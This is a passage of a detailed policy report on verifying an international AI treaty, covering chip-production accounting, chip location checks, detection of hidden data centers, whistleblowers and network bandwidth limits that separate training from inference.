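| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron (nearly all) | Stacks shipped, and to whom |
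| Advanced packaging | TSMC (most) | Processors and stacks received, finished packages, failures |
| Testing | TSMC and specialist testing firms | Chips that pass or fail, and each chip's identity |
| Server assembly | Dell, Supermicro, Lenovo, HPE, Gigabyte | Chips received and servers shipped |

Nvidia's chips reach customers by several routes, according to *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026). Some customers buy directly from Nvidia or a server maker. Others buy through a few large distributors, such as TD Synnex and Ingram Micro, which supply many small resellers around the world. Inspectors could therefore track new chips most easily before the servers leave the assembly plant.

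### Checking one count against another

Inspectors can start by estimating the most chips a plant could make. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) suggests basing the estimate on the plant's floor area or its number of lithography machines, since each machine can process a limited number of wafers a day. It also suggests examining samples of partly made chips to confirm that the plant is making the approved design.

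A tighter account follows the chips themselves. It starts with the number of processors that fit on a wafer. An H100's processor covers 814 square millimeters, and a wafer has an area of about 70,700 square millimeters, which is enough for 87 processors. But rectangles do not fit neatly inside a circle. A standard formula allows for the waste at the edge, where d is the wafer's diameter and S is the processor's area:

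Processors per wafer ≈ πd² ÷ 4S − πd ÷ √(2S) = 86.8 − 23.4 ≈ 63

Some of the 63 will be faulty, and engineers call the share that work the yield. TSMC does not publish it, so suppose that it is 70 percent and that a fab starts 1,000 wafers. An H100 uses five stacks of memory, so the accounts should look like this:

Working processors = 1,000 × 63 × 0.70 = 44,100

Memory stacks needed = 44,100 × 5 = 220,500

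If the packaging plant ships 43,000 finished H100s and shows inspectors 1,100 that it ruined, every processor and memory stack is accounted for. But if the plant received 225,000 stacks, it has to show inspectors the other 4,500 or say where they went.

The yield is the least reliable number in this account. If it was really 71 percent and the fab reported 70, 630 working processors would be missing from the books. That is nearly five times the 130 H100s that could finish, in 90 days, a training run that the MIRI draft prohibits. Three wafers, at 44 working processors each, are enough for 130 H100s, and a fab could easily falsely report three wafers in a thousand as broken.

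A looser training limit makes this problem much smaller. A cheat would need about 130,000 H100s to break a ceiling of 10²⁷ FLOP. A fab that understated its yield by one percentage point would have to do so over more than 200,000 wafers to supply them.

Chipmakers keep their yields secret because customers and competitors could use them to estimate what a chip costs to make, which would help customers bargain and competitors set prices. Inspectors also could not look up a normal yield, because yield rises as engineers fix problems and depends on what the seller counts as a working chip. The H100's processor has 144 main computing units, but Nvidia sells it with only 132 switched on, so a processor with a few faulty units can still pass. If Nvidia accepted processors with more faulty units, the yield would rise without any change at the fab.

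The memory count helps because it does not depend on the processor's yield. Using the 630 missing processors would also take 3,150 memory stacks, which come from other companies, mostly in South Korea. Those companies also want to keep their yields secret, but a cheat would need matching false figures from both a fab and a memory maker. Inspectors would also have to test samples of finished chips, because the H200 has the same processor as the H100 but six stacks instead of five. The check would miss chips without high-bandwidth memory, such as those made by the American company Cerebras, which keep their working data on the processor itself.

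Inspectors would not need to estimate the yield if they followed every processor, good or bad. Fabs already test each processor while it is still on the wafer and record the result. If all 63 processors on a wafer either went on to packaging or were crushed in front of an inspector, none could go missing. The inspector would learn the yield, however. A sealed counting machine that reported only whether the totals matched might hide the yield from a rival government, though both sides would have to trust the machine.

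This kind of access is more intrusive than watching the gates, as monitors did at Votkinsk under the INF treaty. But guarding the gates alone would be of little use, because a briefcase could hold 130 bare processors. A bare processor is useless until it is packaged with memory, though, and few plants can do that. If inspectors could be stationed permanently at only one kind of plant, a packaging plant would be a good choice.

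### What Article VI would require

Under Article VI of the MIRI draft, the treaty's technical staff would monitor processors and memory stacks from fabrication through testing, packaging, assembly, sale and transport, until they were in a declared data center. Scher and colleagues leave the inspection methods to a future annex.

If the technical staff could not track a plant's output, the plant would have to stop making AI chips until they could. Its owner would have a strong reason to cooperate, because idle fabs are very expensive. But an owner who kept inspectors out could not easily show them that the plant had stopped. Satellites and electricity records can show whether a fab is running, but not whether it is making AI chips or phone chips.

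The draft also sets rules for sales, which are stricter for machines than for chips:

| Goods | Sale within or between member states | Sale to anyone else |
|---|---|---|
| AI chips | Normally approved, with tracking | Normally refused |
| Equipment for making AI chips | Only if the whole Executive Council agrees | Normally refused |
| Other advanced chips, and the equipment to make them | No restriction | Only with approval and tracking |

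Scher and colleagues would restrict chipmaking equipment more tightly than chips, because chips last only a few years, while a fab can make new ones for many. They worry that a country could join the agreement, build a chip industry with imported machines, and then leave. Their rule requires consensus, so the United States and China could each veto any member's purchase of these machines. The United States could keep blocking EUV machines for Chinese fabs, as it has for years, but China could also block them for TSMC's plants in Arizona. American negotiators might find that veto hard to accept, though it would be one of the clearer benefits for China.

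The Executive Council could also cap the world's yearly output of AI chips at a level that replaces old chips and lets the total stock grow modestly. This would reduce the advantage of a state that stockpiled chips before leaving the agreement. If the world had 50 million H100-equivalents and each lasted four years, replacing them would take 12.5 million a year, less than half of the roughly 30 million that factories added in 2026, based on Epoch AI's growth figures. A cap would leave the fabs' machines in place, so a state that broke the agreement could return to full production within months. Only the rules on equipment, or the closure of some plants, would limit that.

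Most of these inspections would take place in Taiwan, which China claims as its own territory. Scher and colleagues suggest copying the arrangement for Taiwan's nuclear sites, which the IAEA inspects under a three-way agreement with Taiwan and the United States. The precedent is useful, but Beijing may care more about who inspects the world's most important chip factories than who inspects a few reactors.

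### Stopping production altogether

If tracking proved impossible, Scher and colleagues would accept a ban on all new AI chips. Inspectors would then have no new chips to follow, but they would still have to check that closed fabs stayed closed and that other fabs made no AI chips.

Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025), in *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, develop this option into a full plan for a moratorium on chip production. They argue that rival states could easily verify the moratorium independently, because fabs are huge, expensive and fragile. They see no technical obstacle to confirming that a fab has shut down, from satellite images and electricity use, or to watching for the construction of new ones. They consider inspections of working fabs less ready and say these would need significant effort before use.

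These ratings favor the moratorium only if whole fabs close. TSMC's advanced plants also make processors for phones and laptops, so closing them would affect far more people than a ban on AI chips needs to. If the plants stayed open for those products, inspectors would have to go inside and examine wafers, much as they would under Article VI. Their job would be easier, though, because a single wafer of AI processors would be a violation regardless of yield.

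The moratorium also assumes that the world has not yet built enough computing capacity for dangerous AI. That was more plausible when Barnett and colleagues wrote in 2025, and they say the plan's effectiveness depends on how soon governments adopt it. Under a limit as low as MIRI's, existing chips would need monitoring even if factories made no more.

### China's own factories

The figures for TSMC and the Korean memory makers leave out China's domestic supply chain, which American inspectors would care about most. Huawei designs China's leading AI chips, and SMIC, the country's largest contract chipmaker, fabricates processors for it. SMIC has no EUV machines because the Dutch government has not allowed ASML to sell them to China. It prints the finest layers in several passes on older machines, which takes longer and produces more defective chips. China has also lacked a large domestic source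 of high-bandwidth memory. CXMT, its main maker of ordinary memory, has been trying to produce it, and Huawei said in 2025 that its 2026 chips would use Huawei's own high-bandwidth memory.

Production is growing despite these problems. Townhall's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026), an opinion column by a former congressman who opposes new export controls, puts Huawei's shipments in China at 572,000 AI chips in the first half of 2026, up from more than 300,000 a year earlier. Huawei's chips are slower than Nvidia's best, but even if each equaled only half an H100, six months' shipments would come to 286,000 H100-equivalents. That is more than twice what a training run would need to exceed even the loosest ceilings.

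Yield would be an even bigger problem for inspectors in China than in Taiwan. Outsiders know little about what share of SMIC's chips work, and the Chinese government has strategic reasons to keep it that way. If a fab started 1,000 wafers of H100-sized processors with a yield somewhere between 30 and 50 percent, it could produce anywhere from 18,900 to 31,500 working chips. If Huawei used Chinese memory, American inspectors could not compare SMIC's records with those of foreign memory makers. They would need to count chips inside the Chinese plants, and China would surely demand the same access at TSMC, Samsung and Micron.

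Chinese firms have also used foreign factories. In 2024 TSMC stopped supplying Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer, after a processor it had made for Sophgo was found in a Huawei AI chip. TSMC knew how many processors it had made but was wrong about where they were going. Counting chips at the factory is therefore not enough unless someone also follows them to their final owner.

### Could a state build a secret factory?

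Koopmanschap and Barten think nobody could secretly make frontier AI chips today or in the next few years, because the fabs are too large and complex. Tracking chipmaking machines is another way to catch a secret project. An EUV machine travels in dozens of freight containers, and ASML's engineers install and maintain it, so the company knows where each one is.

This is less reassuring if a state can settle for worse chips. SMIC already makes AI processors without EUV machines, and China has bought many of the older lithography machines that SMIC uses. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that ASML still expects about 20 percent of its 2026 revenue to come from China. Tracking only new EUV machines would miss most of this equipment. Inspectors would also need an inventory of the older machines, many of which make ordinary chips for cars and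 appliances.

Koopmanschap and Barten agree that a secret fab becomes more feasible as a violation takes less computation, but they point out that the fab would still be larger and easier to detect than the data center where its chips would run. This seems right for a new fab. Hidden chips are more likely to come from a plant that inspectors already know about, because three extra wafers there would be much less conspicuous than a new building.

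### Following chips after they ship

After a chip leaves the factory, inspectors need a better way to identify it than a serial number, which smugglers can copy. In the Supermicro smuggling case, American prosecutors allege that the defendants shipped servers to China, then deceived inspectors with non-working replicas that carried the manufacturer's labels and serial-number stickers.

Recent AI chips also contain a secret cryptographic key, which is much harder to copy. In a process called attestation, an inspector's computer sends the chip a random number, the chip signs it with the key, and the signature shows which chip replied. Avellar and Grunewald suggest checking printed serial numbers first, then confirming them by using attestation on a working chip. Under a treaty, a plant could register each key when it tested the finished chip, so the chip would be on record before it had an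 owner.

Avellar and Grunewald also propose testing the register by asking owners to send in randomly chosen chips, which would work much like random checks in person. The owner would have 24 to 48 hours to ship the chip to a nearby American embassy or consulate, where staff would check it and return it. The deadline would make it hard to bring a chip back from another country in time. They argue that this would not disturb data centers much, because operators already swap out faulty chips. One supercomputing center replaced about 0.45 percent of its chips each year.

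Transport and storage are the hardest stages to watch. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* reports that smugglers typically divert chips in transit, often by reselling them through a short-lived company in a third country. A chip in a crate has no power, so it cannot answer a remote check. Baker suggests requiring warehouses and data centers to hold chips for a minimum time before sending them on, so that inspectors arriving unannounced can check the chips against the records. The IAEA uses a similar method at some nuclear plants, where operators record what they have received and keep it on site for an agreed period. Inspectors could also set a deadline for each new chip to come online and look for any that miss it.

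### Locating a chip by the speed of its reply

The most developed remote check uses the speed of light. A landmark server, a computer at a known location, sends a challenge to the chip and measures how long the signed reply takes. Nothing travels faster than light, which covers 300 kilometers in a thousandth of a second (a millisecond). As the signal has to go there and back, the chip can be no farther away than:

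Maximum distance = speed of light × response time ÷ 2

Suppose a chip should be in southern Malaysia and a server in Singapore gets its reply after 4 milliseconds. Because no signal travels faster than light, the chip must be within 600 kilometers of Singapore. It cannot be in Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometers away, because a reply from there would take at least 17 milliseconds. Light travels about a third slower in fiber-optic cable than in a vacuum, so inspectors who assumed the signal went by cable could narrow the limit to 400 kilometers. But then an owner with a faster connection than they expected could make a distant chip seem closer.

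A slow reply is much less informative, because a busy network can delay it and an owner can delay it on purpose. The method can therefore prove that a chip is near a server, but not that it is far away. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes how to improve the estimate by combining the delays from several servers and using past measurements to find the most likely location.

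Avellar and Grunewald estimate that the system would cost under $1 million for the chip software and between $2.5 million and $12.5 million a year for the servers. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) cites an estimate by CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, that the system would be accurate to about 20 miles at best. That would usually identify the country, which is enough for export controls, but it would not show whether a chip was in a declared data center or in a warehouse across town. Putting a trusted server inside each declared site would help, since the measurement is much more precise at short range, according to *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025).

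### How far to trust the reply

The location check works only if the reply comes from the right chip. Scher and Thiergart consider theft of the chip's secret key the main weakness, because someone with the key could answer from one place while the chip worked in another. *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* (Tee and Happel, 2026) notes that Nvidia did not design its current protections to withstand advanced attacks by people who physically have the chip. A government would have the equipment for such an attack, though a smuggler might not.

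Tee and Happel try to identify a chip by its tiny manufacturing differences, without using a key. Their program makes the many computing units on a chip race to update a shared counter. The order the units finish in varies from chip to chip, and the program records it as a fingerprint. The inspector chooses a new starting number each time, so an old answer can't be reused. In a test on 24 Nvidia H200s, the program identified the right chip in 98.8 percent of single attempts, and in every case when it took the better of two attempts.

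These are good results for a first attempt, but telling 24 chips apart is far easier than telling millions apart. Tee and Happel have not shown that the fingerprint stays the same as a chip ages or heats up, or that nobody could imitate it. The program's slowness also makes it hard to work out a chip's distance from its response time. Each run takes about 2.9 seconds. If the running time varied by 1 percent, or 29 milliseconds, the uncertainty in the distance would be about 4,350 kilometers, because light could travel that far and back in that time.

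Scher and colleagues, relying on a 2024 estimate, expect it to take two to five years to develop chips that could resist a state cheating in secret. Until then, they would put chips in declared buildings with inspectors. Remote checks could still help inspectors decide which buildings to visit first.

### Nvidia's software and American law

Nvidia already has software that estimates where its chips are. According to The Decoder's *Nvidia develops location tracking for AI chips*, customers could choose whether to install it, and it uses network delays instead of GPS. The software is part of Fleet Intelligence, a service Nvidia sells to help customers manage their chips. Nvidia says that a small program on each server reports on the condition of the chips, and that attestation confirms they are genuine.

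On 30 November 2026, Nvidia announced that cloud companies outside the United States that specialize in renting out AI chips would have to use its Fleet Intelligence service. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) reports that the company presented this as a response to smuggling. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* adds that Nvidia will inspect chips after delivery and use the service to verify their locations during American government inspections. Nvidia has not disclosed a start date or a penalty for refusing. The service covers more than 100,000 chips, about a fifth of the number that CoreWeave alone owned at the end of 2025.

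Congress may soon make some form of tracking compulsory. The Chip Security Act, as introduced in 2025, would have required location checks on exported AI chips within 180 days, according to TechRadar's *Congress wants geotracking tech in high-end GPUs*. A House committee approved it unanimously in March 2026. The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026) reported in November that the Senate had added it to the annual defense bill, along with two other chip bills. The Trump administration had commented on the bills without endorsing them.

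On 3 December the last senator whose consent was needed agreed to keep the Chip Security Act, the AI Overwatch Act and the Match Act in the final version of the annual bill, Eastland reports. Congress had not passed the bill by 5 December, but it has passed one every year for half a century. The Chip Security Act would now direct the Commerce Department to require either location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced chips sent abroad. The AI Overwatch Act would block sales of Nvidia's Blackwell chips and equivalent chips to China for at least 18 months. The Match Act would press allies to restrict sales of chipmaking equipment, and companies such as ASML would need American permission to service restricted machines already in China.

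The chip industry's trade association has called the tracking requirement "new, untested, and potentially infeasible", according to Townhall. Nvidia's announcement weakens the claim that it may be infeasible. The larger problem for a ban is that American law would cover only exported chips, and the results would go to Nvidia and the US government. China would be at least as interested in the chips that stay in the United States, and it is already suspicious of the technology. In July 2025 its internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain whether the H20 contained hidden tracking features. Inspectors from both countries would need to run their own landmark servers and hold their own copies of the register, which would have to include chips in the United States.

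## Could a secret data center be found?

If a state kept a large group of chips off the register, it would still need a building, a lot of electricity and cooling equipment to run them. Searchers who have lost track of the chips can therefore look for the building instead. Big data centers are hard to miss, but enforcing the strictest training limits would require finding small ones, which look like many other buildings.

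### What gives a data center away

Nearly all the electricity a computer uses becomes heat. Ten thousand H100 chips and their supporting equipment draw about 10 megawatts, roughly as much as 9,000 American homes, and the operator has to remove that much heat day and night. Researchers at Epoch AI, who catalog large data centers, therefore look in satellite images for cooling units, which are usually rectangular boxes with fans on top. They also look for rows of backup diesel generators and for a substation, which connects the site to the power grid. A factory might have one of these, but few buildings other than data centers have all of them. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* (2026), a large building with only trucks and loading areas around it is probably a warehouse.

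The cooling units also show roughly how big the data center is. Epoch AI's researchers estimate how much heat one unit can remove from its type, its size and its fans, and then calculate:

Power used by the computers = heat removed per unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

The overhead allows for heat from other sources, such as lighting and power supplies. At a Google building in Omaha, the researchers counted seven cooling towers with two 5.5-meter fans each and estimated a capacity of 210.5 megawatts, which almost exactly matched a permit. Where they could compare the model with less direct evidence, its estimates were 77 to 118 percent of the other figure.

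A data center is easiest to watch while it is being built. Analysts can follow the cleared land, the foundations, the steel frame, the roof and the arrival of the cooling units, and can sometimes estimate from the foundations how many rows of computers the building will hold. In April 2025 Khazna, a data center company in the United Arab Emirates, announced that the steel structures of a new site in Ajman were complete, but the Federation of American Scientists found that the foundations were unfinished in an image from earlier that month. After a data center opens, much less is visible from above, mostly parked cars.

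Building and running a secret data center also involves many people and companies. Besides chips, it needs transformers, generators, and cooling and network equipment from specialized suppliers, as well as technicians for as long as it runs. These traces are hard to see from space, but supplier records or technicians could reveal the site.

### What outsiders can see without permission

Koopmanschap and Barten compare the main ways of detecting a data center. The consent each method needs matters as much as its accuracy. A government could use all of the methods to search its own territory, but a foreign rival could count on only a few.

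| Method | What it can show | What a foreign state would need |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite images | Cooling, generators, substations, construction | Nothing from the host |
| Aircraft and drones | The same, in finer detail and from the side | Permission to fly |
| Electricity records | A large load that hardly changes between day and night | The power company's cooperation |
| Sensors on the ground | Vibration, noise and electromagnetic emissions | Access close to the site |
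| Intercepted network traffic | Modest, irregular transfers of data in and out of the site | Nothing from the host |

Network traffic is a weak clue because the chips in a cluster exchange most of their data inside the building. Ground sensors are useful for checking a suspected site, including an underground one hidden from cameras, but nobody can search a whole country with them.

Aerial photographs can be useful for monitoring data centers. In April 2025, photographs from an airplane showed 35 gas turbines at Colossus, the Memphis data center of Elon Musk's company xAI, which had permits for 15. After public complaints, xAI began to remove the extra turbines. A foreign state could not have sent a plane, but satellite images could also have shown the turbines.

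Electricity records can narrow the search for a secret AI data center, but they can't identify one on their own. Smelters, paper mills and large hospitals also use a lot of power at all hours. So do cryptocurrency mines, which are also buildings full of computers. American officials have identified 137 of these mines, with a combined capacity of 10,275 megawatts, an average of about 75 megawatts each.

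Koopmanschap and Barten argue that combining images with electricity records narrows the search more than using either alone, because the two kinds of evidence are independent. If each method missed 30 percent of sites and the misses were unrelated, together they would miss only 9 percent. That calculation is fair for ordinary data centers, but a government trying to hide one would presumably plan for both methods, so the misses would no longer be unrelated.

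Epoch AI has shown that a small group can find many AI data centers using public sources. Koopmanschap and Barten reported that its catalog covered 15 percent of the world's AI chips. The catalog has since grown to cover an estimated 46 percent of the AI computing capacity in operation on 3 December 2026, though the true share could be from 30 to 79 percent. Most of these sites are in the United States, where builders must apply for permits and often announce their plans.

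The researchers also usually had a lead before they looked at an image. For example, they learned from *The New York Times* that Amazon had data centers in Mississippi, searched one county for freshly cleared land, and recognized the buildings because they resembled an Amazon site in Indiana. The Federation of American Scientists concludes that satellite images are much better for following known sites than for finding unknown ones. A secret state project would not publish permits or announcements, so searchers would need leads from other sources.

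### The size at which the search fails

Koopmanschap and Barten work out what a data center would look like at three sizes, assuming that nobody is trying to hide it:

| Size (H100-equivalents) | Power | Visible cooling | Data centers worldwide with at least this much power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 megawatts | Tall cooling towers on the ground, or a large chiller plant | 335 to 1,325 |
| 1,000 | 1 megawatt | Air-cooled chillers, as at a hospital, hotel or supermarket | Between about 1,325 and 30,000 |
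| 100 | 0.1 megawatts | Ordinary outdoor air-conditioning units | 10,000 to 30,000 |

The counts are 2023 estimates by researchers who gave their range for the largest size only a 70 percent chance of being right. They thought it was probably too low because they lacked data on China and on companies' private facilities. After three years of rapid construction, it must be even further below today's total.

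A secret data center of the largest size would have unusually large cooling equipment for its building. Ten thousand H100s fit into about 2,000 square meters, less than a third of a soccer field. In the United States, 43 percent of commercial buildings over 18,500 square meters have a cooling tower, compared with 3 percent of smaller ones. That 3 percent is still well over 100,000 buildings, but an ordinary building may have only a small unit on the roof, while a 10-megawatt site would have a row of tall towers on the ground.

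Data centers with 1,000 H100-equivalents can no longer be distinguished by their cooling equipment, because they use the same chillers as many mid-sized buildings. A facility with 100 fits inside a 12-meter shipping container and uses a type of cooling unit found on 43 percent of American commercial buildings. Better cameras would not help much, because these facilities don't look unusual.

A program that researcher Joshua Clymer wrote to recognize data centers in satellite images provides some evidence that this reasoning works in practice. It found every data center in his sample with a capacity above 10 megawatts but missed all four smaller ones, which had capacities of 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 megawatts. The sample included none between 3.2 and 10 megawatts, so it is unclear where in that range detection begins to fail.

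Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that their 10,000 figure rests on this one open-source analysis. That analysis shows that detection is possible at that size, and intelligence agencies with better images and more analysts might find smaller sites. A real search would be harder, though, because checking a whole country also raises false alarms. If a search wrongly flagged 1 percent of a million buildings, analysts would have to rule out 10,000 of them, perhaps to find one data center.

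There are also exceptions above 10 megawatts. Epoch AI notes that Amazon's standard data center has no obvious cooling fans outside, even though it can hold tens of thousands of Amazon's own AI chips. Epoch AI's researchers expect this design to become less practical as chips draw more power in less space. For now, a building can be well over Koopmanschap and Barten's line and still lack the feature they rely on most, even if nobody has tried to disguise it.

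Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that they cannot rule out a government hiding a data center with 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though they think hiding 100,000 would be difficult. They also stress that researchers have hardly studied deliberate concealment. So nobody outside the intelligence agencies has good grounds for saying how often it would succeed.

A search that reliably found sites of 10,000 H100s would go a long way toward enforcing the loosest proposed treaties, because that many chips would need more than three years to reach a ceiling of 10²⁷ FLOP. It would contribute much less to enforcing the strictest. A site of 1,000 H100s, which satellite analysts would probably overlook, could reach MIRI's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP in 12 days.

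Better chips make secret data centers harder to find each year, because a building's power use is what reveals it and newer chips need less power for the same computation. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that AI chips do about 1.6 times as much computation per watt each year. At that rate, a site drawing 10 megawatts would go from 10,000 H100-equivalents to about 41,000 in three years and look much the same from above.

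### Data centers under the sea

Some people have worried that a state could hide a data center on the seabed, out of view of satellite cameras. Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser (2026), in *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?*, examined whether this could work for a training run on 100,000 H100-equivalents. Underwater data centers already exist. From 2018 to 2020, Microsoft kept a sealed steel capsule on the seabed off Orkney, Scotland, with 864 servers but none of the AI chips used in large training runs. The Chinese company Highlander runs two commercial capsules off Hainan with about 400 servers each.

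Powering and cooling the undersea cluster would be manageable. Teague and colleagues estimate that it would need 150 to 200 megawatts, and undersea power cables already carry several times that. Cooling with cold seawater takes little power. Microsoft used only 3 percent of an earlier test capsule's power for cooling.

The main obstacle to hiding a data center underwater is maintenance. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s over 54 days, unexpected interruptions stopped the work 419 times, or about once every three hours. If failures rose in proportion to the number of chips, a run on 100,000 would stop about every half hour. Technicians fix many of these faults by hand, for instance by reseating a network connector or cleaning dust off a fiber-optic cable. They can't do that inside a sealed capsule without bringing it to the surface. Servers in Microsoft's underwater capsule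 broke down only about an eighth as often as similar ones on land, partly because the capsule held dry nitrogen instead of air, but Teague and colleagues do not expect this to prevent faults in the optical connections. A rich state could install many spares and accept long delays, but at great expense.

Teague and colleagues then ask what outside observers could detect.

**Heat.** The cluster would warm the water flowing past it. The warming depends on how much water carries the heat away:

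Temperature rise = heat released ÷ (heat capacity of water × current speed × width of the site × depth of the water that mixes)

In very calm water, such as a lake, 150 megawatts of heat would warm the surface by at least 0.7°C and perhaps 2.4°C in summer. That would stand out from the natural variation in sea surface temperature, which is 0.3 to 0.5°C in steadier regions. In most open coastal water, the warming would be too small to distinguish from this variation. Satellite images have shown the warm plume of a South Korean nuclear plant up to 100 kilometers away, but that plant releases its heat at the surface and in one place. HotSat-2, a newer commercial satellite, takes thermal images with a resolution of 3.5 meters. It is not suited to measuring exact sea temperatures, but the Federation of American Scientists thinks its images could show heat from the walls, roofs and cooling equipment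 of data centers on land.

Underwater microphones can pick up the hum of an undersea data center's transformers, which is at 100 or 120 hertz, twice the frequency of the electricity supply. Teague and colleagues estimate a detection range of roughly 5 to 20 kilometers in shallow water. A country's territorial sea extends about 22 kilometers from its coast, so a foreign state would probably have to put its microphones inside the other country's waters. Ships, wind farms and pumping stations hum at the same frequencies, so someone would still have to survey the seabed with sonar to identify the source. A treaty could provide for shared microphones and sonar surveys, and a government that refused them would attract suspicion.

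**Radar and cameras** can't show a capsule 35 meters down, but they can show the ships that put it there. Only about 60 ships in the world can lay undersea cables, and perhaps 20 to 30 of those can lay heavy power cables. These ships broadcast their positions, and analysts can use radar images to find one that stops. Teague and colleagues assume that 20 to 30 shipyards could build the steel capsules, and satellites can watch shipyards. Monitoring that began after the work was finished would miss all of this, but frequent repairs would probably bring ships back to the same place.

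Teague and colleagues conclude that a secret cluster at sea is possible but unlikely, and that building one would probably attract attention. They expect a government to prefer a disguised building on land or an underground site, where staff could reach the machines and the construction would look more ordinary. Their estimates are rough, and the sound level could be off by 15 decibels either way. But the conclusion does not depend much on these estimates, because a project small enough to avoid constant repairs would already be hard to find on land and would have no reason to go to sea.

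### Tracking chips or searching for buildings

Scher and Thiergart think verification should concentrate on chips, mainly because developers can increasingly train one model at several sites linked by a network. A state could divide a forbidden run that needs 100,000 H100s among 20 sites with 5,000 each. Each site would draw about 6 megawatts, below the size at which Koopmanschap and Barten consider detection likely. Scher and Thiergart suppose that splitting the work might add 30 percent to the cost, which a government intent on cheating could afford. They expect that a state could hide each of these sites if it already had the chips.

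Most data centers have nothing to do with the treaty. In 2024, AI accounted for less than 20 percent of the electricity that data centers used. Inspectors who wanted to see every large data center would spend most of their time in buildings without AI chips, including some that run secret government networks. Visiting them all would also take too long. At the pace of the chemical weapons inspectors, who visit a couple of hundred plants a year, it would take two to seven years to visit every known data center above 10 megawatts once, and 50 to 150 years to visit all those above 0.1 megawatts.

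Finally, Scher and Thiergart argue that chips come from very few factories. In 2024 they counted fewer than 20 plants that mattered for AI chips, compared with hundreds or thousands of data centers. An inspector who records a chip at the factory knows what to look for later, whereas a satellite analyst has to work out from the outside what a building contains.

These are good reasons to put most of the effort into chips, but they apply best to new ones. Most existing chips have no factory record that a rival government would trust, and perhaps a million have no known owner. If some of those are in a secret data center, tracking new production won't reveal them. Scher and Thiergart accept that a treaty would benefit from monitoring both chips and buildings. Searching for buildings is most useful early on, when the chip register is least reliable and hidden chips are most likely to be in large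 groups.

### People who know

Images, records and sensors can point to a building, but the useful tips in the nuclear cases came mostly from intelligence agencies, and those about the Soviet biological weapons program came mostly from defectors. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), Baker, Kulp and colleagues therefore treat satellite images and inspections of suspicious sites as supplements. They consider whistleblowers, interviews and espionage more robust because a large project needs many people to keep quiet.

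The papers describing three well-known models name 287 contributors for OpenAI's GPT-4, 529 for Meta's Llama 3 and 1,254 for Google DeepMind's Gemini. These lists probably leave out most of the people who built and maintained the data centers or supplied the equipment. Hiding a building takes extra work and contractors, which adds to the number of people who could reveal it.

Baker and colleagues suggest ways to make it easier for employees to talk to inspectors. Employees could privately check their employer's declarations for false statements. Inspectors could meet them regularly in person, which would make it harder for a government to silence one of them, and could offer rewards and anonymity. Interviews might also reveal contradictions between people trying to tell the same story. Baker and colleagues do not know how well any of this would work against a government that chose a small,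 loyal team and watched it closely, and they warn that AI could reduce the number of people a project needs. AI now writes most of the code at the leading companies, so the lists of names from 2023 and 2024 may already be a poor guide to how many researchers a secret project would employ, though it would still need people to install and repair the machines.

A secret network is most likely to be exposed by a whistleblower if it has very many small sites. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* considers a network with tens of thousands of locations, each of which technicians would have to visit for setup and repairs. The government running it could never be sure that no technician would report it. A network of 20 sites, as in Scher and Thiergart's example, would need far fewer people, and a tip about one site might not lead inspectors to the other 19.

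A tip also has to lead to a challenge inspection, which the MIRI draft would let the United States or China block. Negotiators would have to decide how many such inspections to allow. In the 1963 test-ban talks, according to War on the Rocks, each side's number was a political judgment about how much uncertainty its government could accept, not a technical expert's estimate. Agreeing on a number would be harder for AI, because a seismograph records an event at a particular time and place, while inspectors looking for a small data center may have thousands of similar buildings to choose from.

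## How would inspectors know what permitted chips are being used for?

Even if inspectors found every large group of AI chips, they would not know what the chips were doing. The same H100 can run a chatbot or help train a forbidden model. Governments could avoid the problem by keeping the chips switched off, which is the MIRI draft's fallback, but then nobody could use them. If governments let the chips run existing models, inspectors would have to distinguish inference from training.

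Inspectors can confirm that chips are off with little more than a visit, and without learning anything about the owner's code or data. They can check that a cabinet is disconnected, then leave a camera to monitor it and a meter on the power supply to detect any current. Scher and Thiergart would reserve shutdowns for emergencies and transitions.

### Limits on traffic between groups of chips

Slowing the connections between chips could prevent a very large training run while still letting the chips do other work. Such a run uses thousands of chips, and developers usually give each group of chips a full copy of the model. Each group processes different data and calculates how it would adjust each of the model's parameters. The groups then exchange and average these proposed adjustments, called gradients, before starting the next batch. Each exchange is about as large as the model itself because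 there is one gradient for every parameter.

Inference needs far less traffic than training, because a group of chips can answer a request by itself. The group only has to receive the text of the question and send back the text of the answer.

Scher and Thiergart calculated the difference for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which has 405 billion parameters. Meta trained it on groups of 128 H100s that finished a batch about every 6.2 seconds. A gradient takes up 2 bytes, so each group had to send, and also receive:

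405 billion × 2 bytes ÷ 6.2 seconds ≈ 131 billion bytes per second

For inference, they assumed that a group reads 40,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) per second, at 17 bits each:

40,000 × 17 ÷ 8 = 85,000 bytes per second

On these figures, training needs about 1.5 million times as much traffic. Newer methods let developers train over slower connections, so Scher and Thiergart allowed for a 10,000-fold reduction in traffic, which still leaves 13 million bytes per second. They suggested an illustrative limit of 125,000 bytes per second, which is enough for text inference but about 100 times too slow for training.

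Under the limit, loading the model onto a group of chips would take 75 days, so the network equipment would need a switch that occasionally allowed full speed, perhaps once every 48 hours. The limit might also be too low for images and video. Inspectors would check the switches and cables in person and by camera, and might enclose each group in metal to block radio signals. The method's main advantage is that inspectors would never need to see the owner's code, data or weights.

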